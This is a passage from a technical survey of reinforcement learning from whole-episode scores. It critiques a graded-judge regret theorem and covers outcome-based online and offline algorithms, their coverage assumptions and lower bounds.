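The agent stacks the L weight vectors into one vector w of length Ld and fits it to the first n grades by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat w_n = \arg\min_{\|w\| \le B} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_w(y_t \mid \tau_t) .$$

These weights give an estimated expected grade $\hat R_n(\tau)$ for every trajectory. The agent adds a margin of error $b_n$ and caps the result at the top grade:

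$$\bar R_n(\tau) = \min\left\{ \hat R_n(\tau) + b_n,\; L - 1 \right\}, \qquad b_n = \frac{4L\,e^{4B}}{\eta\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_n)} \sqrt{\frac{C^2}{2n} \log\frac{4}{\delta}} ,$$

where η = $e^{-4B}/2$ and C = $\log(L e^{2B})$. The matrix $\Sigma_n$ measures coverage:

$$\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{nL^2} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j,l} \big(\varphi_j(\tau_t) - \varphi_l(\tau_t)\big)\big(\varphi_j(\tau_t) - \varphi_l(\tau_t)\big)^\top .$$

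The vector $\varphi_j(\tau)$ has length $Ld$, with $\varphi(\tau)$ in the block for grade $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_n$, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_n)$, is small when the data contain little information about some direction of the weights.

The agent then plays the policy with the highest average optimistic reward. As with pass-or-fail labels, this policy may need memory, and finding it is hard. Elahi and colleagues therefore approximate it with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. They give each state-action pair a parameter θ and choose action a in state s with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta_{a,s})$. The gradient of the optimistic value is

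$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \bar R_n(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

so actions from trajectories with high optimistic rewards become more likely. Because the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can simulate trajectories and grade them with its own model. It averages 50 of them for each update in the paper's experiments, without asking the judge for anything.

These policies react only to the current state and ignore even the time step, which can lower their scores. Suppose an agent starts between a coin on its left and a goal on its right, and gets the top grade only if it collects the coin and then reaches the goal within nine moves. An agent that remembers collecting the coin can always do this, but one that sees only its position has to choose left or right at random in the middle, and succeeds at most 53% of the time. The regret theorem doesn't cover this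 approximation, because it assumes the agent finds the best policy of any kind.

### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, according to the theorem,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) \le \frac{16L\,e^{4B}}{\eta\lambda} \sqrt{\frac{NC^2}{2} \log\frac{12N}{\delta}} + 4L\sqrt{N \log\frac{18N\log N}{\delta}} ,$$

where λ is the lowest value of $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_n)$ in any episode from 1 to N. The leading term adds up the margins of error, which shrink like 1/√n. The other term allows for chance differences between the trajectories the agent follows and the average trajectory under its policy. Since 1/η equals $2e^{4B}$, the leading term grows like $e^{8B}$, apart from the factor C.

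Elahi and colleagues assume that $\Sigma_n$ is invertible and well-conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. They don't check whether this assumption can hold, and a short derivation from their definitions shows that it can't.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue is always zero

Adding the same vector v to every grade's weights changes all hidden sums for a trajectory by the same amount, $v^\top \varphi(\tau)$. This multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change and no number of grades can determine v. For example, hidden sums of 5, 6 and 7 give the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 2.

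In the stacked notation, this change is the vector u = (v, …, v). Its product with $\varphi_j(\tau)$ is $v^\top \varphi(\tau)$ for every grade j, so its product with any difference $\varphi_j(\tau) - \varphi_l(\tau)$ is zero, and $u^\top \Sigma_n u = 0$ whatever the agent has observed. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_n$ is therefore always zero, so λ in the theorem is zero and the regret bound is infinite.

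Multiplying out the definition of $\Sigma_n$ shows what remains once this ambiguity is gone. Let

$$G_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \varphi(\tau_t)\varphi(\tau_t)^\top .$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_n$ are d zeros and 2/L times each eigenvalue of $G_n$, repeated L − 1 times. So apart from the undetermined shift, coverage depends only on how much the trajectory features vary.

The shift doesn't affect any predicted grade, so the designer can remove it by convention. Amani and Thrampoulidis set the weights of one outcome, "no click", to zero. Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2025), in *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, point out the same zero eigenvalue in the softmax function and require the weights of all outcomes to sum to zero. Either convention would work for grades, but the choice changes the constant in the theorem. The smallest eigenvalue is 2/L² times that of $G_n$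 if one grade's weights are zero, and 2/L times that of $G_n$ if the weights sum to zero. With four grades, the bound is four times smaller under the sum-to-zero convention.

### Coverage at the start and later

Even then, the theorem fails in the first episodes. A single trajectory gives information about only one direction of the features, so with seven features the smallest eigenvalue of $G_n$ stays at zero for at least six episodes. The theorem uses the lowest value since episode 1, so λ is zero whenever there is more than one feature. A burn-in phase would solve this by having the agent play varied policies until $G_n$ had a reasonable smallest eigenvalue, and the bound would apply from then on. A burn-in of n₀ episodes adds at most (L − 1)n₀ to the regret.

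The paper notes that when the matrix isn't invertible, one can in practice use a regularised estimator, which penalises long weight vectors. This makes the estimate unique, but the theorem covers only the estimator without a penalty. A penalty also wouldn't fix a margin based on the smallest eigenvalue. If the penalty's weight stays constant relative to the average loss, it keeps pulling the estimate towards zero. If its weight shrinks like 1/n, as in the pass-or-fail algorithm, the eigenvalue in an untested direction also shrinks like 1/n. The margin $b_n$ is then proportional to √n, so it grows as the agent gains experience.

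Coverage also has to last, which conflicts with low regret in many tasks. Suppose some feature is nonzero only under policies that are at least 0.3 grades worse than the best. Regret of at most √N limits these policies to √N/0.3 episodes, or a share of 1/(0.3√N). The smallest eigenvalue of $G_N$ can't be larger than that share, so dividing √N by the eigenvalue gives a regret bound that grows at least in proportion to N. The theorem can therefore guarantee √N regret only if good policies keep producing varied trajectories. In the paper's grid-world test, one of the seven features records whether the agent ends the episode on a danger square, and an agent that has learned to avoid the square rarely collects new data about that feature.

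### A bonus that does not direct exploration

The margin $b_n$ is the same for every trajectory, so it can affect the choice of policy only through the cap at L − 1. If $b_n$ is at least L − 1, every trajectory has the optimistic reward L − 1 and all policies tie. If $b_n$ is so small that no trajectory reaches the cap, the margin adds the same amount to the value of every policy. The agent then plays the policy that has the highest value under its current estimates, as it would without a margin.

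Between these extremes, the cap can change the agent's choice, but it doesn't favour unfamiliar trajectories. For example, with grades from 0 to 3 and a margin of 1, one policy might always produce trajectories with an estimated grade of 2.2, while another produces 2.9 or 1.9 with equal probability. The second has the higher average estimate, 2.4. But after adding the margin and capping each grade at 3, the first policy averages 3 and the second 2.95, so the agent chooses the first, regardless of how often it has tried either policy.

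The margin has no more effect in the REINFORCE version. If two actions are equally likely and lead to estimated grades of 2 and 1, the average gradient for the better action's parameter is 0.25. Adding 0.5 to both grades leaves it at 0.25. In general, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average gradient, though it can make estimates from simulated trajectories noisier.

Amani and Thrampoulidis use a bonus that depends on the option. When the options are trajectories, the bonus is proportional to the same kind of uncertainty $u_k(\tau)$ as in the pass-or-fail algorithm. This uncertainty is largest for unfamiliar trajectories.

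Suppose an agent can choose trajectory x, with features (1, 0), or trajectory y, with features (0, 1). It has tried x once, receiving the lowest grade, and y 999 times. With a regularisation constant of 1, the uncertainty is 0.71 for x and 0.03 for y, so the agent has a strong reason to try x again. Elahi and colleagues' margin is very large here because the smallest eigenvalue of $G_n$ is only 0.001, but it is equally large for both trajectories. If x is actually better by 0.2 grades, an agent that relies on its estimates may keep choosing y and lose 200 grades in every 1,000 episodes.

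The theorem therefore relies entirely on the coverage assumption for exploration. If coverage is good enough that every estimated grade is within e of the true one, the policy with the highest estimate is within 2e of the best. An agent with no margin would have the same guarantee.

### How large the bound is

For four grades, B = 1, 6,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the leading term of the bound is about 2.7 × 10⁸/λ and the other term is about 5,100. No agent can lose more than 3 grades per episode, or 18,000 in total. The sum of the two terms is below 18,000 only if λ exceeds about 21,000.

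Since features have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of $G_n$ add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. With seven features and weights that add up to zero, λ is at most 1/14. The leading term of the regret bound is then at least 3.7 billion, and the bound becomes informative only after more than 700 trillion episodes. The assumption B = 1 alone is far more useful. It keeps all expected grades within 0.49 of each other, which limits the regret over 6,000 episodes to about 2,900.

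Loose steps in the proof account for some of this size. One step allows the expected grade to change by up to $2Le^{4B}$, or 437, for each unit of error in the weights, but the true limit is (L − 1)/2, or 1.5. Another assumes the estimated weights can make some grades much less likely than is possible when each grade's weights are limited to B/L. Correcting both steps would reduce the leading term by a factor of nearly 6,000, to about 46,000/λ, which is still at least 640,000 with seven features.

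The margin $b_n$ has the same problem. With these values and λ = 1/14, it stays above 3 for about 5 trillion episodes, during which every policy ties and the judge's grades don't affect the agent. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that the constants can make the margin large in practice. Their experiments use 10/√n instead, which falls to 0.13 after 6,000 episodes, but the theorem doesn't apply to this smaller margin.

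The leading term is even larger for a realistic judge. Allowing the judge to give the top grade 90% of the time means raising B from 1 to 6.6, which multiplies the term by about 10²⁰.

### Repairing the theorem

The printed proof also contains an error that affects the rate. It shows that the excess loss of the estimated weights is at least proportional to the square of their error, but later drops the square. The proof bounds the excess loss by a quantity of order 1/√n, so it bounds the error only to order $1/n^{1/4}$. After 10,000 episodes, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Adding up these errors gives regret of order $N^{3/4}$, which is still sublinear. The same part of the proof applies a probability inequality for fixed weights to weights that depend on the data.

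A standard argument avoids both problems. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is an average of n random terms, each with mean zero given the past, so its length is of order 1/√n. The curvature of the loss then limits the error in the estimated weights to the same order. With this argument, plus a convention for the shift and a burn-in phase, regret grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, as long as coverage lasts. This part of the theorem can be saved, but an agent without a margin would do equally well.

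Removing the coverage assumption requires a bonus that depends on the trajectory. Amani and Thrampoulidis prove a regret bound for their bandit algorithm without this assumption. For grades from 0 to L − 1, the bound is of order $L^{5/2} d\sqrt{\kappa N}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here κ again measures how flat the softmax curve can become, and it grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

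Neither paper extends this result to episodes. The agent would add each trajectory's bonus to its estimated grade, cap the result at L − 1 and play the policy with the highest average capped grade. The proof could follow the one for sums, which averages the uncertainty over trajectories and applies the elliptical potential lemma. With known transitions, the regret should therefore have the same order as in the bandit problem, plus a term of order L√N.

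For the same four grades and seven features, the explicit bandit bound is about 410,000 after 6,000 episodes, using Amani and Thrampoulidis's upper limits on the curvature constants. It becomes informative after about 3 billion episodes, which is far fewer than 700 trillion but still far too many for a human judge. Finding the best policy also remains hard because the bonus depends on the whole trajectory.

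If the transitions are known and deterministic, no extension is needed. Each sequence of actions then produces one trajectory, so choosing a trajectory is a bandit problem with up to $A^H$ options. For a finite set of options, Boudart and colleagues prove a leading regret term of order $dR\sqrt{LN/\kappa_*}$, where $R$ is the length of the vector of outcome values, and a lower bound of the same order. Their algorithm explores first, as a repaired version of the graded algorithm would, and then chooses optimistically.

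By definition, R²/κ* is the variance of the grade that the best option receives. The leading term of the regret bound is therefore of order σd√(LN), where σ is the standard deviation of that grade. If all four grades are equally likely under the best option, σ is 1.12. If the best option gets the top grade 97% of the time and each other grade 1% of the time, σ is 0.37, and the leading term is about three times smaller. A judge who grades excellent work clearly and consistently thus lowers the regret bound in the long run. But the bound also has a fixed term of order κd²L², which can be very large for such a judge. *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (2026) derives another bandit bound whose leading term grows like √(N/κ*).

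These later bounds don't carry over directly to random transitions, because they assume that the learner picks one feature vector and receives an outcome from the softmax model at that vector. With random transitions, a policy produces a mixture of trajectories, and its expected grade generally differs from the grade the model predicts for their average features. The regret analysis then needs the averaging argument above, and an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities also needs transition bonuses like those for pass-or-fail scores.

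## Fitting rewards and values together in large state spaces

Most of the algorithms so far need a table of states or known features with a simple link to the reward. A robot that learns from camera images may have neither, and its designer can at most supply a class of candidate functions, such as all possible settings of a neural network. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that episode scores can still be enough to find a good policy. The score is again a noisy sum of step rewards, but the rewards can depend on states and actions in any way the candidate functions can represent. The number of episodes needed depends on the size of the function classes, the horizon and the variety of situations the agent can bring about, but not on the number of states.

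### Candidate rewards and values

Chen and colleagues scale rewards so that every episode's total lies between 0 and 1. In a 20-step task with step rewards up to 1, an error of 0.05 on this scale is 1 point of unscaled reward.

The agent has a class of candidate reward functions r and a class of candidate value functions f. The number $f_h(s,a)$ is a guess at the total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The true values Q* satisfy the Bellman equation

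$$Q^*_h(s,a) = r^*_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s',a')\right],$$

where r* is the true reward and s′ is the next state. The theorem makes two assumptions about the classes:

- **Realizability:** they contain r* and Q*.
- **Bellman completeness:** for every candidate r and f, a third class, with members g, contains the right-hand side of the equation with r and f in place of r* and Q*.

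Completeness is a more demanding assumption than realizability. Adding functions to the value class never breaks realizability, but it can break completeness because the third class may then need new functions too.

### Coverability

Let $p_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy π reaches state s at step h and takes action a there. The coverability coefficient is

$$C = \min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_H}\ \max_{h,\pi,s,a}\ \frac{p_h^\pi(s,a)}{\nu_h(s,a)},$$

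where each $\nu_h$ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and π ranges over the policies that take the best-looking action under some candidate f. A small C means that a single well-chosen distribution of data could cover all these policies.

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that coverability is equivalent to cumulative reachability, which is easier to picture. At each step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives a total for that step, and C is the largest total over the H steps.

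Suppose a robot sees one of a million images at each step and has four actions. If the images appear at random whatever the robot does, the highest probability for each image-action pair is one in a million, and summing over the four million pairs gives C = 4. If the robot can choose exactly which image it sees next, the highest probability for each pair is 1, and C is four million. In a tabular problem with S states and A actions, C is at most SA.

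C can also be huge in a simple task if the state has to record the past. In the combination lock described earlier, the reward is a function of state and action only if the state includes the digits entered so far. The agent can reach each of the $A^H$ combinations with certainty, so C is $A^H$.

### The joint objective

At the start of each round, the agent looks for the pair (f, r) that maximises

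$$\alpha \max_a f_1(s_1,a) \;-\; \mathrm{BE}(f,r) \;-\; \sum_i \Big(\sum_{h} r_h(s_h^i,a_h^i) - y_i\Big)^2 ,$$

where i runs over all past episodes and $y_i$ is the score of episode i. The objective rewards a high value at the starting state $s_1$, which makes the agent optimistic. The last term is the error in predicting scores. BE, the Bellman error, measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation when r is the reward. The scores enter only through the last term, so r is the only link between them and the values.

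To define BE, let

$$E_h(g) = \sum_i \Big(g(s_h^i,a_h^i) - r_h(s_h^i,a_h^i) - \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i,a')\Big)^2 , \qquad \mathrm{BE}(f,r) = \sum_h \Big[E_h(f_h) - \min_g E_h(g)\Big] .$$

Subtracting the minimum corrects for randomness in the transitions. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state with value 1 or a state with value 0. Its true value is 0.5, yet the squared difference from the next state's value is always 0.25. A false value function that assigns 0.5 to both states would have no error at this step, so it would look better than the true one. The best g also has an average squared error of 0.25 here, so after the subtraction the true values have an error near zero. Completeness ensures that the third class contains such a g.

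The weight α is proportional to H/ε, where ε is the loss the designer will accept. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε², so α grows as the square root of the amount of data. The two error terms add up over all episodes and eventually outweigh a high value estimate that the data don't support.

### Collecting the data

Each round consists of H episodes. The agent uses the greedy policy π for the chosen f, which always picks the action with the highest f. In episode h, the agent follows π for h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, which could take the same action everywhere. Only the last episode follows π to the end. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a mixture that picks one of the T greedy policies at random for each new episode.

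The task with four trajectories shows what the switch adds. Suppose the agent has played only ac and bd. A candidate reward that is 0.1 too high for a and d and 0.1 too low for b and c predicts both scores correctly, but it overestimates ad by 0.2. If the reference policy always takes c at step two, the round for bd also includes an episode of bc. The candidate underestimates the score of bc by 0.2, which increases its error on the data.

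In general, let $e_h$ be the difference between a candidate reward and the true one at step h. Let $\bar e_h(s)$ be the total difference that the reference policy accumulates on average from state s at step h to the end, with $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_{H+1}$ set to zero. Comparing episodes that switch after h − 1 steps with episodes that switch after h steps isolates the quantity

$$e_h(s_h,a_h) + \bar e_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \bar e_h(s_h) .$$

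This is potential-based shaping again. The agent can't learn the error in each step reward, but it can learn a shaped version of that error, and the shaped errors sum to the error in the score. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum over steps of the average squared shaped error under π is at most four times the sum, over the H episodes of a round, of the average squared score error.

Coverability of state-action pairs is enough because each shaped error depends on a single transition, not on a whole trajectory as a score error does. If a candidate fits the earlier data well but is wrong about the new policy, the new policy must put much of its probability on transitions that the earlier policies rarely made. A small C limits how often this can happen. Over T rounds, the expected errors under the new policies add up to order √(CT), ignoring factors that depend on H and the function classes.

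### The bound

With exact realizability and completeness, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is roughly the number of parameters needed to specify a function for one step. For the robot with random images, four actions, 20 steps and d = 10, the bound is 128 million episodes for an error of 0.05, again leaving out constants. It would be the same with a billion images.

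The general method has no such advantage in a small table. With 10 states and 4 actions, C and d are both at most about 40, and the bound for ε = 0.05 is 5.1 billion episodes. The bound for UCBVI-TS, the sampling algorithm for tables, happens to be the same for an average loss of 1 point.

According to Chen and colleagues, the bound is larger by a factor of about H than the one for GOLF, which uses the reward from every step. The theorem also allows the classes to miss the true functions by a small amount, but this approximation error is multiplied by up to order CH² and added to the loss. With C = 4 and H = 20 steps, the factor is 1,600, so an error of 0.0001 could add 0.16 to the loss. Finding the best pair (f, r) requires a maximisation with a minimisation over g inside it, and the paper gives no efficient method for this.

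### How separate fitting gets trapped

A simpler approach fits the reward to the scores first, then explores as though the fitted reward were correct. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which this approach fails forever. Each step has one state. The choice at step one makes no difference, and at step two the agent goes up or down. There are two candidate rewards, of which r¹ is the true one.

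| Reward | Step one | Up | Down | Score with up | Score with down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r¹ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| r² | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both candidates predict 0.39 for down, so they fit equally well as long as the agent only goes down. Noise in the scores doesn't break the tie. In the worst case, the fitting procedure always returns r².

The agent then explores with GOLF. It keeps every value function whose total Bellman error is below a threshold and follows the one with the highest starting value. The table shows the errors for one episode in which the agent goes down, with rewards taken from r².

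| Value function | Start | Up | Down | Greedy choice | Squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q¹ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | up | 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08 |
| Q² | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | up | 0 + 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Q³ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | down | 0.20² + 0 = 0.04 |
| Q⁴ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | down | 0 |

(The printed proof gives errors of 0.01 and 0.28 for Q², which don't match its own table of values. The conclusion is the same with the correct errors.)

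At first, all four functions are below the threshold, so the agent follows Q³ and goes down. The error of Q³ never exceeds that of Q¹ or Q², so whenever either of these is below the threshold, Q³ is too, and it has a higher starting value. Once Q³ is eliminated, only Q⁴ is left, which also gives down a higher value than up. The agent therefore never goes up and loses 0.01 in every episode, or 100 over 10,000 episodes, although both classes contain the truth and satisfy completeness.

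The joint objective eventually makes the agent switch from going down to going up, even if its reference policy always goes down. After n episodes of going down, the pairs (Q¹, r¹) and (Q⁴, r²) both have no error, with objectives of 0.40α and 0.39α respectively. With either reward, the objective for Q³ is at most 0.59α − 0.04n, so it drops below that of (Q¹, r¹) after about 4.75α episodes, and the agent then goes up.

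Efroni and colleagues also fit the reward before planning, as do Chatterji and colleagues, but their algorithms are optimistic about the reward itself or add random noise to it. As in the earlier example with 1,000 episodes of ac, an agent that has only gone down is far more uncertain about the score with up, so it has good reason to try up. The trapped agent ignores this uncertainty because it keeps only one fitted reward and allows for errors only in the values. Choosing the more favourable of the two tied rewards would also free it, since r¹ permits a score of 0.40 and r² only 0.39. (The algorithm for graded scores fits the reward first too, but its margin is the same for every trajectory, so it relies on coverage instead.)

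### Deterministic transitions

If every action has a certain outcome, the agent doesn't need a separate reward class. The Bellman equation then holds without the average, so each step reward equals $Q^*_h(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$. A candidate f therefore predicts a score directly:

$$\hat y_f(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big[f_h(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\Big],$$

with $f_{H+1} = 0$. The agent maximises α times the starting value minus the squared errors of these predictions. It needs neither completeness nor the third class, and each round is a single episode in which it follows the greedy policy to the end.

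In the example with up and down, Q¹ and Q⁴ both predict 0.39 for down, while Q² predicts 0.19 and Q³ predicts 0.59. The scores therefore rule out Q² and Q³, and the optimistic agent prefers Q¹ to Q⁴ because Q¹ has the higher starting value. The agent then goes up and finds the better score.

This shortcut fails when transitions are random. Suppose again that an action earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The true values predict a score of 0.5 in both cases, but the actual scores are 1 and 0. The squared error therefore includes noise from the transitions, which the agent can't separate from errors in f.

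The bound for deterministic transitions is of order C′dH⁴/ε², where C′ is the average coverability over possible starting states. The coverability from a fixed starting state is the largest number of state-action pairs that the candidate policies can reach at any one step. The bound has an extra factor of H, but the algorithm is much simpler.

### When scores need exponentially more episodes

If C is large, step rewards can still make a task easy when the reward has a simple form. Scores may not. Chen and colleagues prove this with another two-step task. The agent chooses a from a list of M vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and the next state s is the vector it chose. Any two vectors on the list have an inner product of at most 2/3. One vector on the list, v, is the secret target, and the rewards are

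$$r_1 = \tfrac13\left[1 + a^\top v + \max(0,\ a^\top v - \tfrac23)\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\left[1 - s^\top v\right].$$

The agent's second action has no effect. Since s equals a, the linear terms cancel in the total:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \max(0,\ a^\top v - \tfrac23).$$

The expected score is 7/9 if the agent picks v and 2/3 if it picks any other vector. A wrong choice therefore rules out only that vector. The list can contain about $1.5^{d/2}$ vectors, and the agent has to try a large share of them to find a policy within 0.1 of the best.

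With step rewards, $r_2$ shows how close each choice is to v. The problem is then an ordinary linear bandit, which takes about d²/ε² episodes. With d = 200 and ε = 0.1, that is 4 million episodes, whereas the list can contain 4 × 10¹⁷ vectors.

Both rewards are generalized linear functions, meaning that each applies a curve to a linear function of the features. The difficulty arises because adding the two rewards destroys the information that each contains. It doesn't come from flat curves, as it did for near-certain passes and failures, since the slopes here are between 1/3 and 2/3 in absolute value. The example needs the kink in $r_1$, because without it every choice would score 2/3 and there would be no best choice to find. The example therefore doesn't conflict with the √N regret bounds that Liu and colleagues and others prove for linear MDPs.

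The task violates the assumption of low coverability because the agent can reach each vector with certainty. C is therefore at least M, and the positive theorem's bound is also exponential in d. Realizability and completeness can both hold with function classes whose logarithmic size is only of order d. With step rewards, a simple reward function can compensate for high coverability, but with episode scores even a generalized linear reward function is not always simple enough.

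### From sample complexity to regret

The theorem for random transitions bounds sample complexity but not regret. It shows that the greedy policies are within ε of the best on average, but the agent follows each of them to the end in only one of H episodes. In the others, it switches to a reference policy that may be terrible. With 20 steps per episode, up to 19 of every 20 episodes could therefore score close to zero throughout learning.

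An agent can still achieve sublinear regret by exploring first and then committing to the policy it finds. Let K = CdH³. Exploration takes about K/ε² episodes, each of which loses at most 1. Afterwards, each of the remaining episodes loses at most ε, so

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) \le \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2} + N\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side is smallest when ε = (2K/N)^{1/3}, which gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) \le 1.9\, K^{1/3} N^{2/3} = 1.9\, H\,(Cd)^{1/3} N^{2/3},$$

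up to the constants and logarithms in the original bound. With step rewards up to 1, the regret in points is larger by a factor of H.

For the robot with random images, K is 320,000. Over a billion episodes, the best choice is ε = 0.086. The agent explores for 43 million episodes and then loses up to 86 million in total over the rest, so its average loss per episode is at most about 0.13. If the number of episodes, N, isn't known in advance, the agent can plan for one episode, then two, then four, starting afresh each time. This multiplies the bound by less than 3.

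*Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, for step rewards, low coverability gives regret of order √(CN), ignoring factors for the horizon and the function class. For episode scores with deterministic transitions, the simpler algorithm also achieves √N regret, because its bound applies to the policies it plays. Choosing the smallest ε that N episodes allow gives regret of order H²√(C′dN). Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't show whether the same rate is possible for random transitions, because it relies on the episodes that end with the reference policy.

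### Learning from stored scores

An agent may also have to learn only from scored trajectories that someone else has already collected. Its loss is then measured by how far the final policy falls short of the best one, since there is no regret during learning. Fitting rewards and values separately can work here if the data are varied enough, because the agent doesn't have to decide what to explore.

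Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study this problem with language models in mind, where a judge can mark each step of an argument (process supervision) or only the final answer (outcome supervision). Their method splits the data in half. It fits a reward function to the scores in one half by least squares, uses this function to add step rewards to the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from stored step rewards. If $\hat V^\pi$ is the value of π under the fitted reward, then with high probability

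$$\left|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\right| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of scored trajectories and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. Again, totals lie between 0 and 1. The concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest factor by which π visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data.

A cruder analysis would compare the probabilities of whole trajectories. Suppose the data come from choosing randomly between two actions at each of 20 steps, and π always takes the same action. Then π visits its state-action pairs at most twice as often as the data do, so $C_\pi$ is 2. But π produces its own trajectory 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often as the data do.

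To avoid the larger factor, Jia and colleagues prove that the average squared error of a predicted score under π is at most about H³$C_\pi$ times the average under the data. Given a state, what happens after it is independent of what happened before. If the data policy often passes through that state, a reward that predicts total scores well must therefore have nearly the same error on every path into it, because any variation would show up in the totals. The error up to each common state is then almost a fixed number, as with a potential, and these numbers cancel along new combinations of steps from the data.

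This argument requires data from a single Markovian policy, which can choose at random. Suppose the logs come equally from two drivers, one who always plays ac and one who always plays bd. Each offer then appears in half the episodes, so the coefficient for ad is only 2. But the candidate reward from before still fits both scores perfectly and overestimates ad by 0.2. Pooled logs can violate the theorem's assumptions even when they seem varied.

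The theorem also helps little when the state is the entire text so far, as in a language model that writes one word at a time. The last state then contains the whole trajectory, so the two measures of coverage coincide.

If the stored data include enough episodes of both up and down, separate fitting avoids the earlier trap because r² predicts 0.38 for up instead of 0.40. If up never occurs in the data, the coefficient for up is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

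Some language model developers use a different substitute for step rewards, action values, which they estimate by restarting the task from intermediate steps and averaging the final scores. Jia and colleagues show that this can select a bad policy, because adding up action values counts later rewards more than once. Suppose action x earns 0.5 now and nothing later, while y earns nothing now and 0.4 at the next step. The action values add up to 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y. Advantages, which are action values minus the average value in each state under some fixed policy, avoid this error. Using them as rewards changes the value of every policy by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

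### How much stored data scores require

In the method of Jia and colleagues, the data have to cover every policy that the learner might output, since an error in the fitted reward could make a poorly covered policy look best. OPAC, the algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), needs the data to cover only the best policy. It fits rewards and values jointly, as Chen and colleagues do, but is pessimistic, because optimism about untested actions is useful only to an agent that can test them. Among the pairs of value function f and reward function r that fit the data reasonably well, OPAC looks for the pair that makes its current policy look as bad as possible. It then shifts probability towards actions with higher f and repeats the search.

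With step rewards between 0 and 1 and scores between 0 and H, OPAC needs about H⁴$C_{\pi^*}$/ε² trajectories, where π* is the best policy and ε is now in points. Jia and colleagues' bound is H times larger on the same scale. Ren and Xie also prove that some tasks require H⁴/ε² trajectories from any method, even though these tasks have deterministic transitions, one state per step, and only two actions.

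The fourth power of H comes from the same calculation as the earlier lower bound of d√(HN), but with noisier scores. The assumptions allow a score to be any noisy number between 0 and H with the right average, so its standard deviation can be of order H. From n trajectories, the learner can't detect differences much smaller than H/√n at any of the H steps, so it can lose about H²/√n in total. Reducing this loss to ε takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

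For step rewards, the known lower bound over all tasks is H³/ε², so Ren and Xie conclude that learning from scores adds a factor of H. But the extra factor depends on how noisy the scores are. If the noise comes only from independent step rewards, its standard deviation is of order √H, and the same calculation gives H³/ε². The extra factor is therefore due as much to inconsistent scoring as to adding up the rewards.

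Learning can be much harder when an episode's score is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose one of two actions is correct at each step, and an episode scores 1 only if all H choices are correct. If the stored data come from random choices, the coefficient for the best policy is 2, but only one trajectory in $2^H$ succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that any learner's expected loss is at least ¼(1 − n/2^{H−1}) in the worst case, where n is the number of trajectories. With 20 steps, bringing this bound below 1/8 takes more than 262,000 trajectories, and each additional step doubles that number.

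Ren and Xie also give conditions under which a nonlinear score is learnable. The score must be computable backwards from the last step, with each stage linear in the result for the later steps, and two coefficients must be moderate. The coefficient κ compares differences between step rewards with the differences they cause in the scores, and χ compares them with the differences they cause in the Bellman equation. If both coefficients are polynomial in H, so is the number of trajectories in Ren and Xie's bound. In the task where every choice must be correct, κ is at least H·2^{H−1}, which is more than 10 million for 20 steps.

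When the score is the sum of the rewards at each step, χ is 1, but κ is infinite if the reward class contains two shaped versions of the same reward. Such versions assign different rewards to individual steps but always give the same score. The general bound then gives no guarantee, although OPAC's bound for sums still holds.

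## Low regret without estimating the reward

The algorithms so far mostly fit a reward to the scores and then plan with it, but low regret doesn't require finding the true reward. Policy-gradient methods use the scores to adjust the policy directly, without fitting a reward. This can be simpler, and if rewards change from one episode to the next, there is no fixed reward to estimate.

### Policy gradients on episode scores

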